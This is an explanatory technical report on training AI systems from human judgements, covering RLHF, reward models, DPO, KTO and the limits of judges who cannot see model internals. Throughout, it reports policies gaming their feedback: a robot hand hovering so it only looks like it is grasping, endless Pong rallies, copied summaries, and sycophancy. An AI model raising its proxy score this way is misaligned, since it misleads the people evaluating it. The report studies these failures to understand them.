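# Training AI systems from human judgements when the judge cannot inspect internals

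## What the judge sees and what stays hidden

Developers train many AI systems on human verdicts. A person, called the judge, picks the better of two outputs or marks a single output acceptable or unacceptable, and an algorithm then adjusts the system so that its later outputs get better verdicts. The best-known version of this method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became a standard step in making chatbots. The system being trained is called the policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability for each input. The judge sees the policy's outputs but not its internals, which are its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an output).

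What a system learns from human judgements can depend heavily on the judge's view. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about joint work with DeepMind, describes a simulated robot hand trained to grasp an object (a ball in the post's animation). People watched pairs of video clips and chose the better attempt. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it appeared to be grasping the ball when seen on a flat screen.

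The hand need not have aimed to fool anyone. People preferred movements that looked like grasping, and training made those movements more probable. Scott Emmons, who has worked on the theory of such cases, gave a similar example in *33*, an episode of Filan's AI safety podcast AXRP, in which a child whose parents want the house clean sweeps the debris under the couch. The child knows the debris is there, but the hand may contain nothing that corresponds to such knowledge, and a judge who sees only clips cannot find out whether it does.

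OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that judges could estimate depth. This fix shows that the judges had lacked a fact about the simulated world, the distance between the hand and the ball. They learned nothing about the network that controlled the hand, and for this task they did not need to. The example is only an illustration, since OpenAI gave no count of judgements and no success rate for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the research paper behind the post, does not mention the hand.

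### Four things a judge may lack

A judge may be unable to see a system's internals or the actions and world state behind its output, and may also lack time or expertise. Only the inability to see internals defines the subject of this report, but the other limits often occur with it and cause many of the failures that researchers report.

Almost no judge can see a model's internals, however patient the judge is. Large language models have billions of parameters, and a person who scrolled through them would learn nothing about whether an answer is honest. Two policies that give the same outputs on every input the judge checks will therefore earn the same verdicts, even if their internal computations would produce different outputs on an input that nobody checked.

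Actions and world state differ from internals because a better camera or a fuller log could often show them. The robot tasks that Christiano and colleagues borrowed normally penalize large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Torques are actions the policy takes, but a viewer cannot see them directly in a clip, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a commercial case in which ChatGPT reads web pages while preparing an answer, and users give the answer a thumbs up or thumbs down without seeing those pages.

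Lack of time also limits what judges notice, though less obviously. Contractors in the 2017 experiments spent three to five seconds on the average comparison. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) observe in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that judges paid per example have a reason to cut corners. Hurried judges also fall back on rules of thumb. When Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained models to summarise articles in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, they told judges to penalise inaccuracy but did not tell them to penalise copying. The resulting models mostly copied whole sentences. The researchers suggest this may be because copying is an easy way to be accurate, or because some judges checked for copied text as a quick test of accuracy.

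Judges can lack the expertise they need even when they have everything else. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and others in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. They class this kind of difficulty as a fundamental limit of RLHF, but consider careless mistakes and partial observation tractable. Partial observation means that the judge sees only some of what the policy did or of the resulting state of the world. The white lines in the hand experiment fit that classification. It seems to fit less well when an assistant has read forty web pages, because a judge given all forty may not have time to read them. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that limited time or attention can amount to partial observation.

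If a policy's activations carry information that the judge lacks, such as the true position of the ball, reading them might make up for a bad camera angle. The 2021 research agenda Eliciting Latent Knowledge starts from this idea. According to Lang and colleagues' summary, it claims that a person needs some way to query the AI system's knowledge of the state of the world to give accurate feedback from partial observations. They described how to do this as an unsolved problem.

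### Two examples and the terms they need

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. In one example, a twenty-year-old asks for tips before his first date, a trip to the beach. The post is the input, a summary of fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) is the output, and the language model is the policy. A judge makes a comparison by reading the post and two summaries and picking the better summary. In a separate exercise, judges marked single summaries from one to seven for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. A verdict that puts one output in a class, such as one of these marks or a thumbs up, is a categorical judgement.

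The true reward is what the judge would want if fully informed. For these summaries, it is roughly how faithfully the text conveys the post to someone who reads nothing else. Nobody can compute it, so the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the judges' choices by giving each summary a score. Training raises this score, called the proxy reward, in place of the true reward.

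The policies trained on human feedback wrote longer summaries than the models they were compared with. Length accounted for about a third of the larger model's advantage over one trained to imitate human-written summaries. Whether a longer summary is better depends on how a reader weighs coverage against brevity, and the judges set that balance through their choices without anyone having decided what it should be.

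One machine-control example is the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that Christiano and colleagues taught to do backflips. The policy receives the robot's positions and velocities and outputs torques. A judge watches two clips, each a second or two long, and picks the one closer to a backflip. If the judge instead marked a single clip as a success or a failure, the verdict would be categorical. The true reward is a clean flip with an upright landing, and the proxy reward is the number the reward model assigns to each moment of movement.

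A policy can raise the proxy reward without raising the true reward, which is called reward hacking. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the video game Pong when they gathered comparisons only at the start of training. The reward model had to score situations that no comparison had covered, and it captured only part of the goal. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless rallies. Leike, Martic and Legg concluded in *Learning through human feedback* (2017) that people must keep giving feedback while the policy learns, so they can spot and correct such behaviour.

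The Pong and robot hand failures look alike but call for different responses. More comparisons would help with Pong, because anyone watching the endless rallies could have marked them down. For the robot hand, more comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the reward model's error, because judges couldn't see it from that angle.

### From paired comparisons to chatbots

The statistical methods are much older than the AI systems. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a way to place items on a numerical scale when people can say only which of two ranks higher. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a related model in 1952, in which the chance of preferring one item over another depends on the difference between their hidden scores. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' Elo points estimates the probability that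 one beats the other.

Several groups had trained software agents from human ratings or rankings before 2017, mostly on small problems or with features that engineers chose. Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to deep neural networks. Their contractors read brief task descriptions and chose the clip in which better things happened, under the instruction "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." They could also declare a tie or press a button marked "can't tell", and the researchers left those "can't tell" cases out of the data. The button helps when judges know they are unsure, but it would not have helped with the hand, because those judges had no reason to think they were missing anything.

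On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons per task brought the policies close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the true reward. On seven Atari games, the researchers used 5,500 comparisons per game, and results varied. In Enduro, a driving game, the policy trained on human feedback did better than one trained on the game's own score, because judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. In Qbert, the policy never cleared the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Small differences between tasks mean little, because each human-feedback result comes from a single training run and one of the researchers supplied the verdicts for two of the robot tasks. More importantly, each experiment took only thirty minutes to five hours of human time, and the judges saw less than one per cent of what the policies did.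 For an Atari game, the researchers estimated the labour at about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing at about $25.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language in 2019, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Judges picked the best of four continuations of a passage. About 5,000 choices were enough to change the text's style, and judges preferred the result to the untrained model's 86 per cent of the time. Summarising took 60,000 choices and produced the copying policies described above. Stiennon and colleagues attributed part of that outcome to a mismatch between what the researchers wanted and what the judges rewarded, and they supervised their own judges much more closely. They collected 64,832 comparisons, and on the pairs that both groups assessed, judges agreed with researchers about 77 per cent of the time. Researchers agreed with one another about 73 per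 cent of the time, which suggests that even careful people with the same goal do not share exactly the same reward.

In 2022 the method reached general-purpose assistants. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors, who ranked outputs for a reward-model dataset of about 33,000 prompts. The resulting models, InstructGPT, followed instructions so much better than GPT-3 that judges preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. InstructGPT also improved on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common falsehoods rather than judges' preferences, giving truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues specified that they had aligned the models to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves.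 By 2023, according to Casper and colleagues, RLHF was the main way that developers adapted large language models before release, including GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat.

### Why people judge outputs at all

The alternative is to write the goal down as a formula, which is easy to get wrong. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm raised that face by flipping the block over instead of stacking it. A fuller formula would also have required the red block to be the right way up and in line with the blue one, but designers tend to discover such requirements afterwards.

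Many goals are easier to recognise than to write down. OpenAI researchers spent two hours on a formula to reward a robot for doing a backflip, multiplying backward rotation by a weighted mix of height and other quantities. The robot flipped, but less elegantly than one that had learned from about 900 human comparisons in under an hour. Demonstrations would not have helped much, since few people can show a one-legged robot how to move its joints. Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons to numerical scores because people found it much easier to judge consistently which of two clips was better than to score each one.

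Training from human judgements depends on the judge being able to recognise success. Krakovna and colleagues list the robot hand beside the Lego arm because the judges failed to do this. Learning the goal from people avoids some specification mistakes but introduces others, because the reward model learns the errors judges make when they cannot see everything relevant.

### What counts as evidence

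Most published results on RLHF are win rates, which measure how often judges prefer the trained policy's outputs. Win rates are poor evidence about what judges miss. Ziegler and colleagues called it perilous to evaluate a model with the same pool of people who trained it, because a policy can score well by fitting their judgements even when those judgements miss what matters. For example, judges who saw the hovering hand only from the original camera angle would have given it a high win rate.

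Researchers can avoid the problem with mathematical proofs, in which they stipulate the true reward and what the judge sees, then derive what training favours. Lang and colleagues use this approach to study hidden behaviour. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, but the assumptions can be unrealistic. Lang and colleagues state that real people do not make choices in the way their model of the judge requires.

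Experiments with simulated judges replace the person with a program. Christiano and colleagues, for example, used a program that preferred whichever clip earned more of the game's real points. The experimenter then knows the true reward and can measure how far the proxy departs from it. But such a study cannot show how people err unless someone has built the right errors into the program. Experiments with human judges include the real errors, but researchers need another way to check the answers, and often there is none for the cases that are hardest to judge.

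Deployed systems show whether failures occur in ordinary use, when ordinary users are the judges. The causes of those failures are harder to identify, because companies change many things between one model and the next. For example, Casper and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it remained unclear how much RLHF causes sycophancy, the habit of endorsing a user's belief when it is false or unsound. Trials in which a person tunes a machine's controller by making comparisons are smaller and more contained, and instruments can record both what the machine did and what the person preferred.

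To test how much it matters that the judge cannot inspect internals, researchers need experiments in which the training signal includes information about them. They can train the same policy twice, once from judgements of its outputs alone and once with a measurement of its activations added, and compare how the two versions behave when no judge is evaluating them. They can also test whether the measurement stays accurate after training has rewarded the policy for scoring well on it.

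## How judgements become a training signal

Developers who train a policy from comparisons usually work in a loop. They sample outputs from the policy, have judges compare them, fit a reward model to the judgements, and train the policy to score well on the reward model. Then they collect new judgements on the trained policy's outputs and repeat the process.

### Sampling outputs and collecting verdicts

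For language models, developers first train a model to imitate good examples, so it can already do the task passably when the loop starts. This model is the starting policy and usually the reference policy too. Stiennon and colleagues used summaries from the current policy, the initial policy and several other models, along with human-written ones from their dataset, so judges compared more than one policy's style of writing.

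Verdicts cost money, so it matters which pairs the judge sees. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different resamplings of the same verdicts, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and sent people the pairs on which the three models disagreed most. They called this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per verdict but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on.

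### Turning verdicts into scores

A reward model for text is typically a copy of the starting policy with a new final layer that outputs a single number. It takes a post and a summary as input and returns a score, r. The Bradley-Terry model converts two scores into the probability that the judge prefers the first output:

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and the probability approaches 100 per cent as the gap grows. Training adjusts the reward model to make the verdicts it was shown as probable as possible, which means lowering this loss:

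loss = −log σ(r of the preferred output − r of the other output)

Suppose the reward model gives summary A a score of 1.2 and summary B a score of 0.2. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that the judge prefers A is 0.731. If the judge picks A, the loss is −log 0.731, or 0.313. Raising A's score or lowering B's reduces the loss, initially at a rate of 1 − 0.731 = 0.269 per point. A training step that moved each score by half that number would put A at 1.334 and B at 0.066, which raises the predicted probability to 0.781 and lowers the loss to 0.248.

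If the judge picks B instead, the loss is 1.313 and the scores move the other way, with a slope of 0.731, so a surprising verdict moves the scores more than an expected one. When many judges see the same pair and 73.1 per cent of them choose A, the opposing changes cancel when the gap between the scores is exactly 1, so the size of the gap reflects how often verdicts disagree.

If every judge picks A over B, the loss keeps falling as A's score rises further above B's, and no finite gap minimises it. Christiano and colleagues limited this by assuming that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95 per cent. They counted a tie as half a vote each way, which pulls the two scores together.

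A single network with shared parameters produces all the scores, so training on a verdict about A and B also changes the scores of summaries that nobody has compared. As a result, tens of thousands of verdicts can supply a score for any possible summary, but a mistake in those verdicts can also spread to the scores of other summaries.

Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scale, because adding 5 to every score changes none of the predictions. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. A summary with a score of 1.2 therefore scored above the human-written average, but a different choice of zero point would have given it a different score.

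*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of these methods, points out that real preferences also break the model's assumptions, for example when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Training the policy against the scores

The policy could now simply maximise the score, but the score is reliable only for outputs like those the judges saw. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Writing π(y) for the probability that the policy gives output y on some prompt, and π₀(y) for the reference policy's probability, training tries to maximise

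expected reward − (1/λ) × KL(π, π₀)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the outputs the policy produces. It is zero when the two policies match. A larger λ weakens the penalty, so training optimises more strongly for the reward. Many papers write the penalty's coefficient as β, which is 1/λ.

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and keeps outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. Raheja and Pochhi note that without the penalty, the best policy under the formula gives all its probability to the single highest-scoring output.

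Text consists of discrete tokens, so an optimiser can't compute a gradient from the score back through the text to the policy's parameters. Developers instead use reinforcement learning, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes an output, the reward model scores it, and the optimiser makes the output more probable if it scored higher than expected and less probable if it scored lower. PPO limits how far the policy can move in one update. In the summarisation work, each summary received one score when it was complete, minus (1/λ) × log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

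The two summaries show where this process settles. Suppose A and B are the only possible outputs, the reference policy gives each a probability of 50 per cent, and λ is 1. At the start the penalty is zero, and A scores 1.2 against B's 0.2, so training makes A more probable. As A's probability rises, its penalty grows and B's becomes a bonus. When A reaches 73.1 per cent, A scores 1.2 − 0.38 and B scores 0.2 + 0.62. Both equal 0.82, so shifting probability between them no longer raises the average score. A policy that always wrote A would average 1.2 − 0.69 = 0.51, which is lower than the untrained policy's 0.70.

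The same condition gives the general solution. If every output must earn the same amount after the penalty, then

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(λ r(y)) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that this policy is the best one by rewriting the objective. For each prompt it equals (1/λ) log Z minus (1/λ) × KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on the policy being trained, and the second is smallest when π equals π*.

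Training in this idealised form reweights the reference policy. Suppose two answers are equally likely under that policy and their rewards differ by 1. At λ = 1, training gives the higher-reward answer 73 per cent of their combined probability, which matches the share of judges who prefer it. At λ = 3, it gives that answer 95 per cent, which is more than that share.

The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If the reference policy gives the better answer a 1 per cent chance and the worse one 99 per cent, the better answer reaches only 17 per cent even at λ = 3. An output that the reference policy never produces keeps a probability of zero, however much judges would like it. Real training reaches this solution only approximately, because the optimiser works from samples and a network can't set every probability independently.

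### Collecting fresh verdicts

Training changes which outputs the policy commonly produces, so the reward model needs new verdicts to avoid failures like the endless Pong rallies. Christiano and colleagues collected verdicts while simultaneously training the policy and the reward model, roughly halving the rate of requests each time the number of training steps doubled. Stiennon and colleagues instead sent judges large batches and retrained their models on all the data collected so far.

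As with the robot hand, no number of rounds will correct an error that the judge cannot see.

### Choosing the best of N instead of training

A developer can use a reward model without changing the policy. In best-of-N, the reference policy generates N outputs, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. With the two equally likely summaries, best-of-N returns A whenever at least one draw is A, which has probability 1 − (1/2)^N. That is 75 per cent for N = 2 and 94 per cent for N = 4, close to the results of training at λ = 1 and λ = 3.

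Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so it makes no difference whether A beats B by 0.1 or by 10. It also limits how far the results can move from the reference policy. No output can become more than N times as likely as it was under that policy, and the KL divergence is at most log N − (N − 1)/N. This bound is 0.64 for N = 4 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

Best-of-N uses less compute in training but more at run time, since every answer requires N attempts. It also needs a reward model that can score outputs one at a time. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) notes that reward models built to take outputs in pairs are awkward for this purpose. Because best-of-N picks the output with the highest proxy reward, it can select for the reward model's mistakes much as training can.

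### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model by running the solution backwards. If the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by exp(λr), then the rewards can be read off from the two policies. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = (1/λ) log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + (1/λ) log Z

Z is a sum over every possible output, which is too expensive to compute for text. But the Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and both contain the same Z term, so it cancels. Write ρ(y) for log(π(y)/π₀(y)), which measures how much more probable the policy makes an output than the reference policy does. Substituting into the earlier loss gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

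loss = −log σ((1/λ) × [ρ(preferred output) − ρ(other output)])

This is the reward model's loss with (1/λ)ρ in place of the score. When training starts, the policy and the reference policy are identical, so every ρ is zero and the loss for each comparison is 0.693. If λ is 1 and training shifts the policy's probabilities from 50 per cent for each summary to 73.1 per cent for A and 26.9 per cent for B, the difference in ρ is 1 and the loss is 0.313. If λ is 3, the probability of A must reach 95.3 per cent before the implied reward gap is 1.

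DPO needs no separate reward model, reinforcement learning or sampling of outputs during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that this makes training simpler and more stable. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as PPO for controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. The DPO loss gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, and they found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

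DPO still uses the judges' verdicts, the Bradley-Terry assumption and the reference policy. If judges preferred a summary because they missed an invented detail, DPO makes that summary more probable, just as training against a reward model would. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the DPO formula can represent any reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model, up to a constant for each prompt that affects neither the predicted comparisons nor the best policy.

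The two methods share an ideal solution but can behave differently before reaching it. Raheja and Pochhi stress that DPO enforces the KL penalty only at the optimum, which in their view helps explain why it overfits more easily than PPO. If a pair has only one verdict in the data, the DPO loss keeps falling as the losing output's probability shrinks towards zero.

The loss can even fall while the preferred output becomes less likely. Suppose two outputs each start at 10 per cent, and training lowers the preferred one to 5 per cent and the other to 1 per cent. At λ = 1 the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.182, although the probability of all other outputs has risen from 80 to 94 per cent. Raheja and Pochhi list this problem, called likelihood displacement, among the known failures of such methods. It matters here because no judge compared the outputs that became more likely.

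Standard DPO works from a fixed set of pairs, so it also omits the last step of the loop. Developers can restore it by sampling new pairs from the trained policy, collecting verdicts and running DPO again.

### Thumbs and stars

Many judgements do not come in pairs. A user who marks one answer with a thumbs up has not compared it with another answer, but the same mathematics can describe the verdict. Suppose the judge approves of outputs whose score is above some threshold c, with some noise:

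P(thumbs up) = σ(r − c)

For an output with score r and a threshold c, the loss is −log σ(r − c) for a thumbs up and −log(1 − σ(r − c)) for a thumbs down. If r is 1.2 and c is 0.2, the chance of approval is 0.731 and the loss from a thumbs up is 0.313. The label acts like a comparison between the output and a fixed standard, so a thumbs up raises the score and a thumbs down lowers it.

A fixed standard gives the scale a reference point, which comparisons lack. If the threshold is the same for every prompt, a developer can assess whether an answer is acceptable as well as whether it beats another. In practice, thresholds vary. A more lenient judge with a threshold of −0.8 would approve of the same answer 88 per cent of the time. If training treats the two judges as one, a difference in their strictness can look like a difference in the quality of the answers each rated.

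Star ratings need several thresholds in increasing order. With five stars there are four, c₁ to c₄, and the model, which statisticians call ordered logistic regression, sets

P(k stars or fewer) = σ(cₖ − r)

Subtracting neighbouring cumulative probabilities gives the probability of each rating. With thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, an answer with a score of 1.2 has a 43 per cent chance of getting five stars and a 6 per cent chance of getting one star. For an answer with a score of 0.2, the chances are 21 and 15 per cent. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the rating the judge gave.

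With these thresholds, three stars is most probable when the score is exactly zero, so a three-star rating pulls high scores down and low scores up. A comparison or a thumbs up can't do this, and one-star and five-star ratings each push scores in only one direction. A developer who treats the stars as ordinary numbers assumes that the step from one star to two means as much as the step from four to five. Learning the thresholds from data avoids that assumption.

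*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* combines ratings and comparisons differently. Its reward model assigns a probability to each rating on a finite scale, and the chance that answer A beats answer B is the chance that A's rating is higher. Labels of good, normal or bad then train the model to place an answer in the right part of the scale. The paper argues that ordinary Bradley-Terry scores make it hard to set a reliable threshold for accepting an answer. Adding the labels changed average accuracy on four reward-model benchmarks by only −0.3 to +0.7 percentage points, depending on model size. However, such benchmarks mostly test ranking, while the labels are meant to fix the absolute scale.

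### Kahneman-Tversky optimisation

DPO needs pairs because Z cancels only when two outputs share a prompt. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, developed a method for single outputs marked desirable or undesirable. They named it Kahneman-Tversky optimisation after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO uses the same quantity ρ as DPO but compares it with a reference point z. With the default weights, the loss is

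1 − σ((1/λ) × [ρ(y) − z]) for a desirable output

1 − σ((1/λ) × [z − ρ(y)]) for an undesirable one

Ethayarajh and colleagues present the coefficient 1/λ (in the notation used here) as a separate setting for attitudes to risk, but say that in practice it works much as it does in DPO. The reference point z is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. Computing it exactly would be slow, so they estimate it by matching each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt and averaging ρ over these mismatched pairs. If the estimate is negative, they set it to zero.

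If ρ is 1.2, z is 0.2 and λ is 1, the loss is 0.269 for an output marked desirable and 0.731 for one marked undesirable. Training makes desirable outputs more probable and undesirable ones less probable. If the policy moves away from the reference policy on all outputs, the reference point z rises along with ρ and the loss does not improve, so the policy has to learn what distinguishes the desirable outputs.

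KTO also almost ignores examples whose labels strongly contradict the model's implied rewards. When DPO's implied reward gap is 5 in the wrong direction, the slope of its loss with respect to that gap is 0.99, close to the maximum. KTO's slope is only 0.007 for an error of the same size. Ignoring such examples helps if someone pressed the wrong button, but Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that KTO can also ignore examples that are difficult and necessary.

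KTO matched or beat DPO in tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, mostly with GPT-4 as a simulated judge. Swapping DPO for KTO in one model raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 40.0 to 53.5. Removing the reference point lowered that score by 4 points. Another test used only one output per prompt, which cut the data by 72 per cent. The simulated judge preferred the KTO model's answers to those in the dataset 63 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for DPO, but each figure had a margin of error of almost 4 points, so the difference may be chance.

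These results are weaker evidence about real thumbs up and thumbs down than the method's design might suggest, because the researchers made most of their labels by splitting comparisons, calling the winner desirable and the loser undesirable. They call this assumption naive, since the loser may be good and the winner may be poor. They also say that a theory built on monetary gambles almost certainly doesn't match how people judge text. They recommend KTO when labels are already binary, especially if one kind is much more common, and suggest considering DPO when comparisons are fairly consistent.

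### What one label adds

A comparison and a thumbs up or down each carry at most one bit of information, but about different things. When two answers are both false, a comparison still marks one as the winner and doesn't record that both were false. Two thumbs down would record that both failed, but not which was worse.

| One verdict | What it indicates about the score | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
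| A preferred to B | A's score is probably higher than B's | The size of the gap, and whether either is acceptable |
| A tie | The two scores are probably close | Whether both are good or both are bad |
| Thumbs up or down | The score is probably above or below the judge's threshold | How far above or below, and where the threshold lies |
| Three stars out of five | The score probably lies between two thresholds | The order of outputs with the same rating |

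Star ratings carry more information per label, up to 2.3 bits, but they can separate similar outputs poorly. Under the thresholds used above, and with independent errors, rating the two summaries separately would put A ahead 55 per cent of the time, B ahead 24 per cent and tie them 21 per cent. A direct comparison picks A 73 per cent of the time.

Christiano and colleagues tested whether comparisons had any advantage besides being easier for people to make consistently. A program supplied either comparisons or the true reward for each clip. On the robot tasks, reward models trained on comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that their exact values were hard to predict. On Atari games, neither kind of data was consistently better.

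A single comparison does not show how strong a preference is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why this can matter with a choice between a safe action that is always mediocre and a risky one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. Choosing well requires knowing how much the three outcomes differ in value, not just their order. A reward model has to infer these differences from patterns across many comparisons.

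Kaufmann and colleagues' method adds evidence of how strong a judge's preference is, such as how long the judge took, since people tend to answer faster when a preference is strong. Some people answer quickly even when their preference is weak, so the method ranks response times only within groups such as one judge's verdicts. In tests with simulated choices and response times, it matched the standard Bradley-Terry method with 61 to 83 per cent of the data. Response times add information about the judge's preference, but not about how the policy produced the output.

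### Where internals enter

Training uses the policy's internals even when the judge cannot inspect them. To make an output more probable, the optimiser must calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect that probability. These values, called gradients, depend on the activations that the policy computed for that output. PPO, DPO and KTO all need gradients, so a developer who could see only the finished text could not run them. Best-of-N needs no gradients from the policy because it does not change the policy's parameters.

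The judge's verdict enters this calculation as a fact about the output. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, leaving out the KL penalty, the update for one sample is

reward of the output × gradient of log π(output)

The first factor depends only on the prompt and the output, while the second depends on the policy's parameters and activations. Two policies that write the same summary through different internal computations therefore receive the same reward, but their gradients may differ and training may change them in different ways.

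The KL penalty uses the probabilities that the policy assigns to its outputs, which a judge normally never sees. It doesn't measure the policy's activations, so two policies with identical probabilities receive the same penalty even if their activations differ. The reward model often starts as a copy of the policy, but it computes its own activations from the finished text and doesn't receive those that the policy computed while writing.

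A reward model can receive information that the judge lacks. In the robot experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the reward model took the robot's observations and actions as inputs, including the torques hidden from the judges. But it was still trained to predict which clip the judge would choose. It could use the torques to make that prediction, but none of its labels indicated when the judge was wrong. A reward model given a policy's activations would have the same limitation if its only labels were judgements of the policy's outputs.

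## Theory: what judgements can reveal about the judge's values

A fitted reward model always produces scores, but they may not match what the judge values. Theorists therefore ask whether the quantity they want to estimate is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. If it is not, collecting more data of that kind cannot solve the problem. The results below assume that the judge sees everything the policy does.

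### What unlimited comparisons would settle

The most favourable result is in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022). A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run of a policy, and its return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Skalse and colleagues assume that a judge compares trajectories as the Bradley-Terry model describes, with returns as the hidden scores, and prove that unlimited comparisons then determine the return of every possible trajectory, up to a single constant added to all of them. These returns are enough to determine which policies are optimal.

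The proof idea is that the developer can use unlimited verdicts on a pair of trajectories to find the exact probability p that the judge prefers the first. Inverting the logistic function then gives the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which equal the difference between the two trajectories' returns.

The second step goes from trajectories to policies. The developer can set one trajectory's return to zero and work out every other return by comparison with it. If that trajectory's true return isn't zero, every return is off by the same amount. A policy's expected return is an average over trajectories, so it is off by that amount too, and the best policy doesn't change.

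For a chatbot, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because judges compare only answers to the same prompt. These differences don't change the best policy, because a policy only chooses among answers to the prompt it receives. In the earlier formula for the best policy, adding 5 to the score of every summary of the beach-date post multiplies both the numerator and Z by exp(5λ), so the probabilities stay the same. The constant matters only when someone compares scores across prompts, for example to find the posts that the model summarises worst.

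The result also assumes that the developer knows how noisy the judge is. A judge who is twice as consistent makes the same choices as one whose values lie twice as far apart. Getting this factor wrong multiplies all the estimated returns by the same constant. This doesn't change the optimal policy, but in training with a KL penalty it has the same effect as changing λ.

A judge who makes mistakes reveals more about their values than one who never does. In the earlier example, the judge chooses between a mediocre option and a gamble that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. A noiseless judge's rankings of the good, mediocre and catastrophic outcomes fit values of 1, 0.5 and 0, but they also fit 1, 0.5 and −100. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent, the gamble is worth 0.99 on the first set of values and −0.01 on the second, so a judge would prefer the gamble only with the first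 set. A noisy judge's mistakes would show which set is right, because the judge would confuse outcomes more often when their values are close. But Skalse and colleagues stress that this information depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and that real data are unlikely to match assumptions about the noise perfectly.

Even under ideal assumptions, comparisons do not determine the reward for events that cannot happen in the training environment. If a simulated robot never encounters stairs, the reward model's scores for climbing them depend on how the network extrapolates, not on any judge's comparisons.

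### Preference cycles and Nash learning

A single score per output cannot represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, describe two ordinary ways for such cycles to arise. One is a judge who looks at several features and picks whichever option is better on most of them. Suppose three ways for a robot to move rank as follows:

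| Movement | Position | Speed | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

A beats B on position and stability, B beats C on position and speed, and C beats A on speed and stability. Pooling several people's judgements can also produce a cycle. If each of the three columns is one person's ranking, each person is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons from each pair would give all the movements the same score and predict an even split for every pair.

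Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, respond by dropping the score. They train a preference model that takes two outputs together and predicts how often a randomly chosen person would prefer the first. Training then looks for a policy π that does as well as possible against its worst opponent:

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

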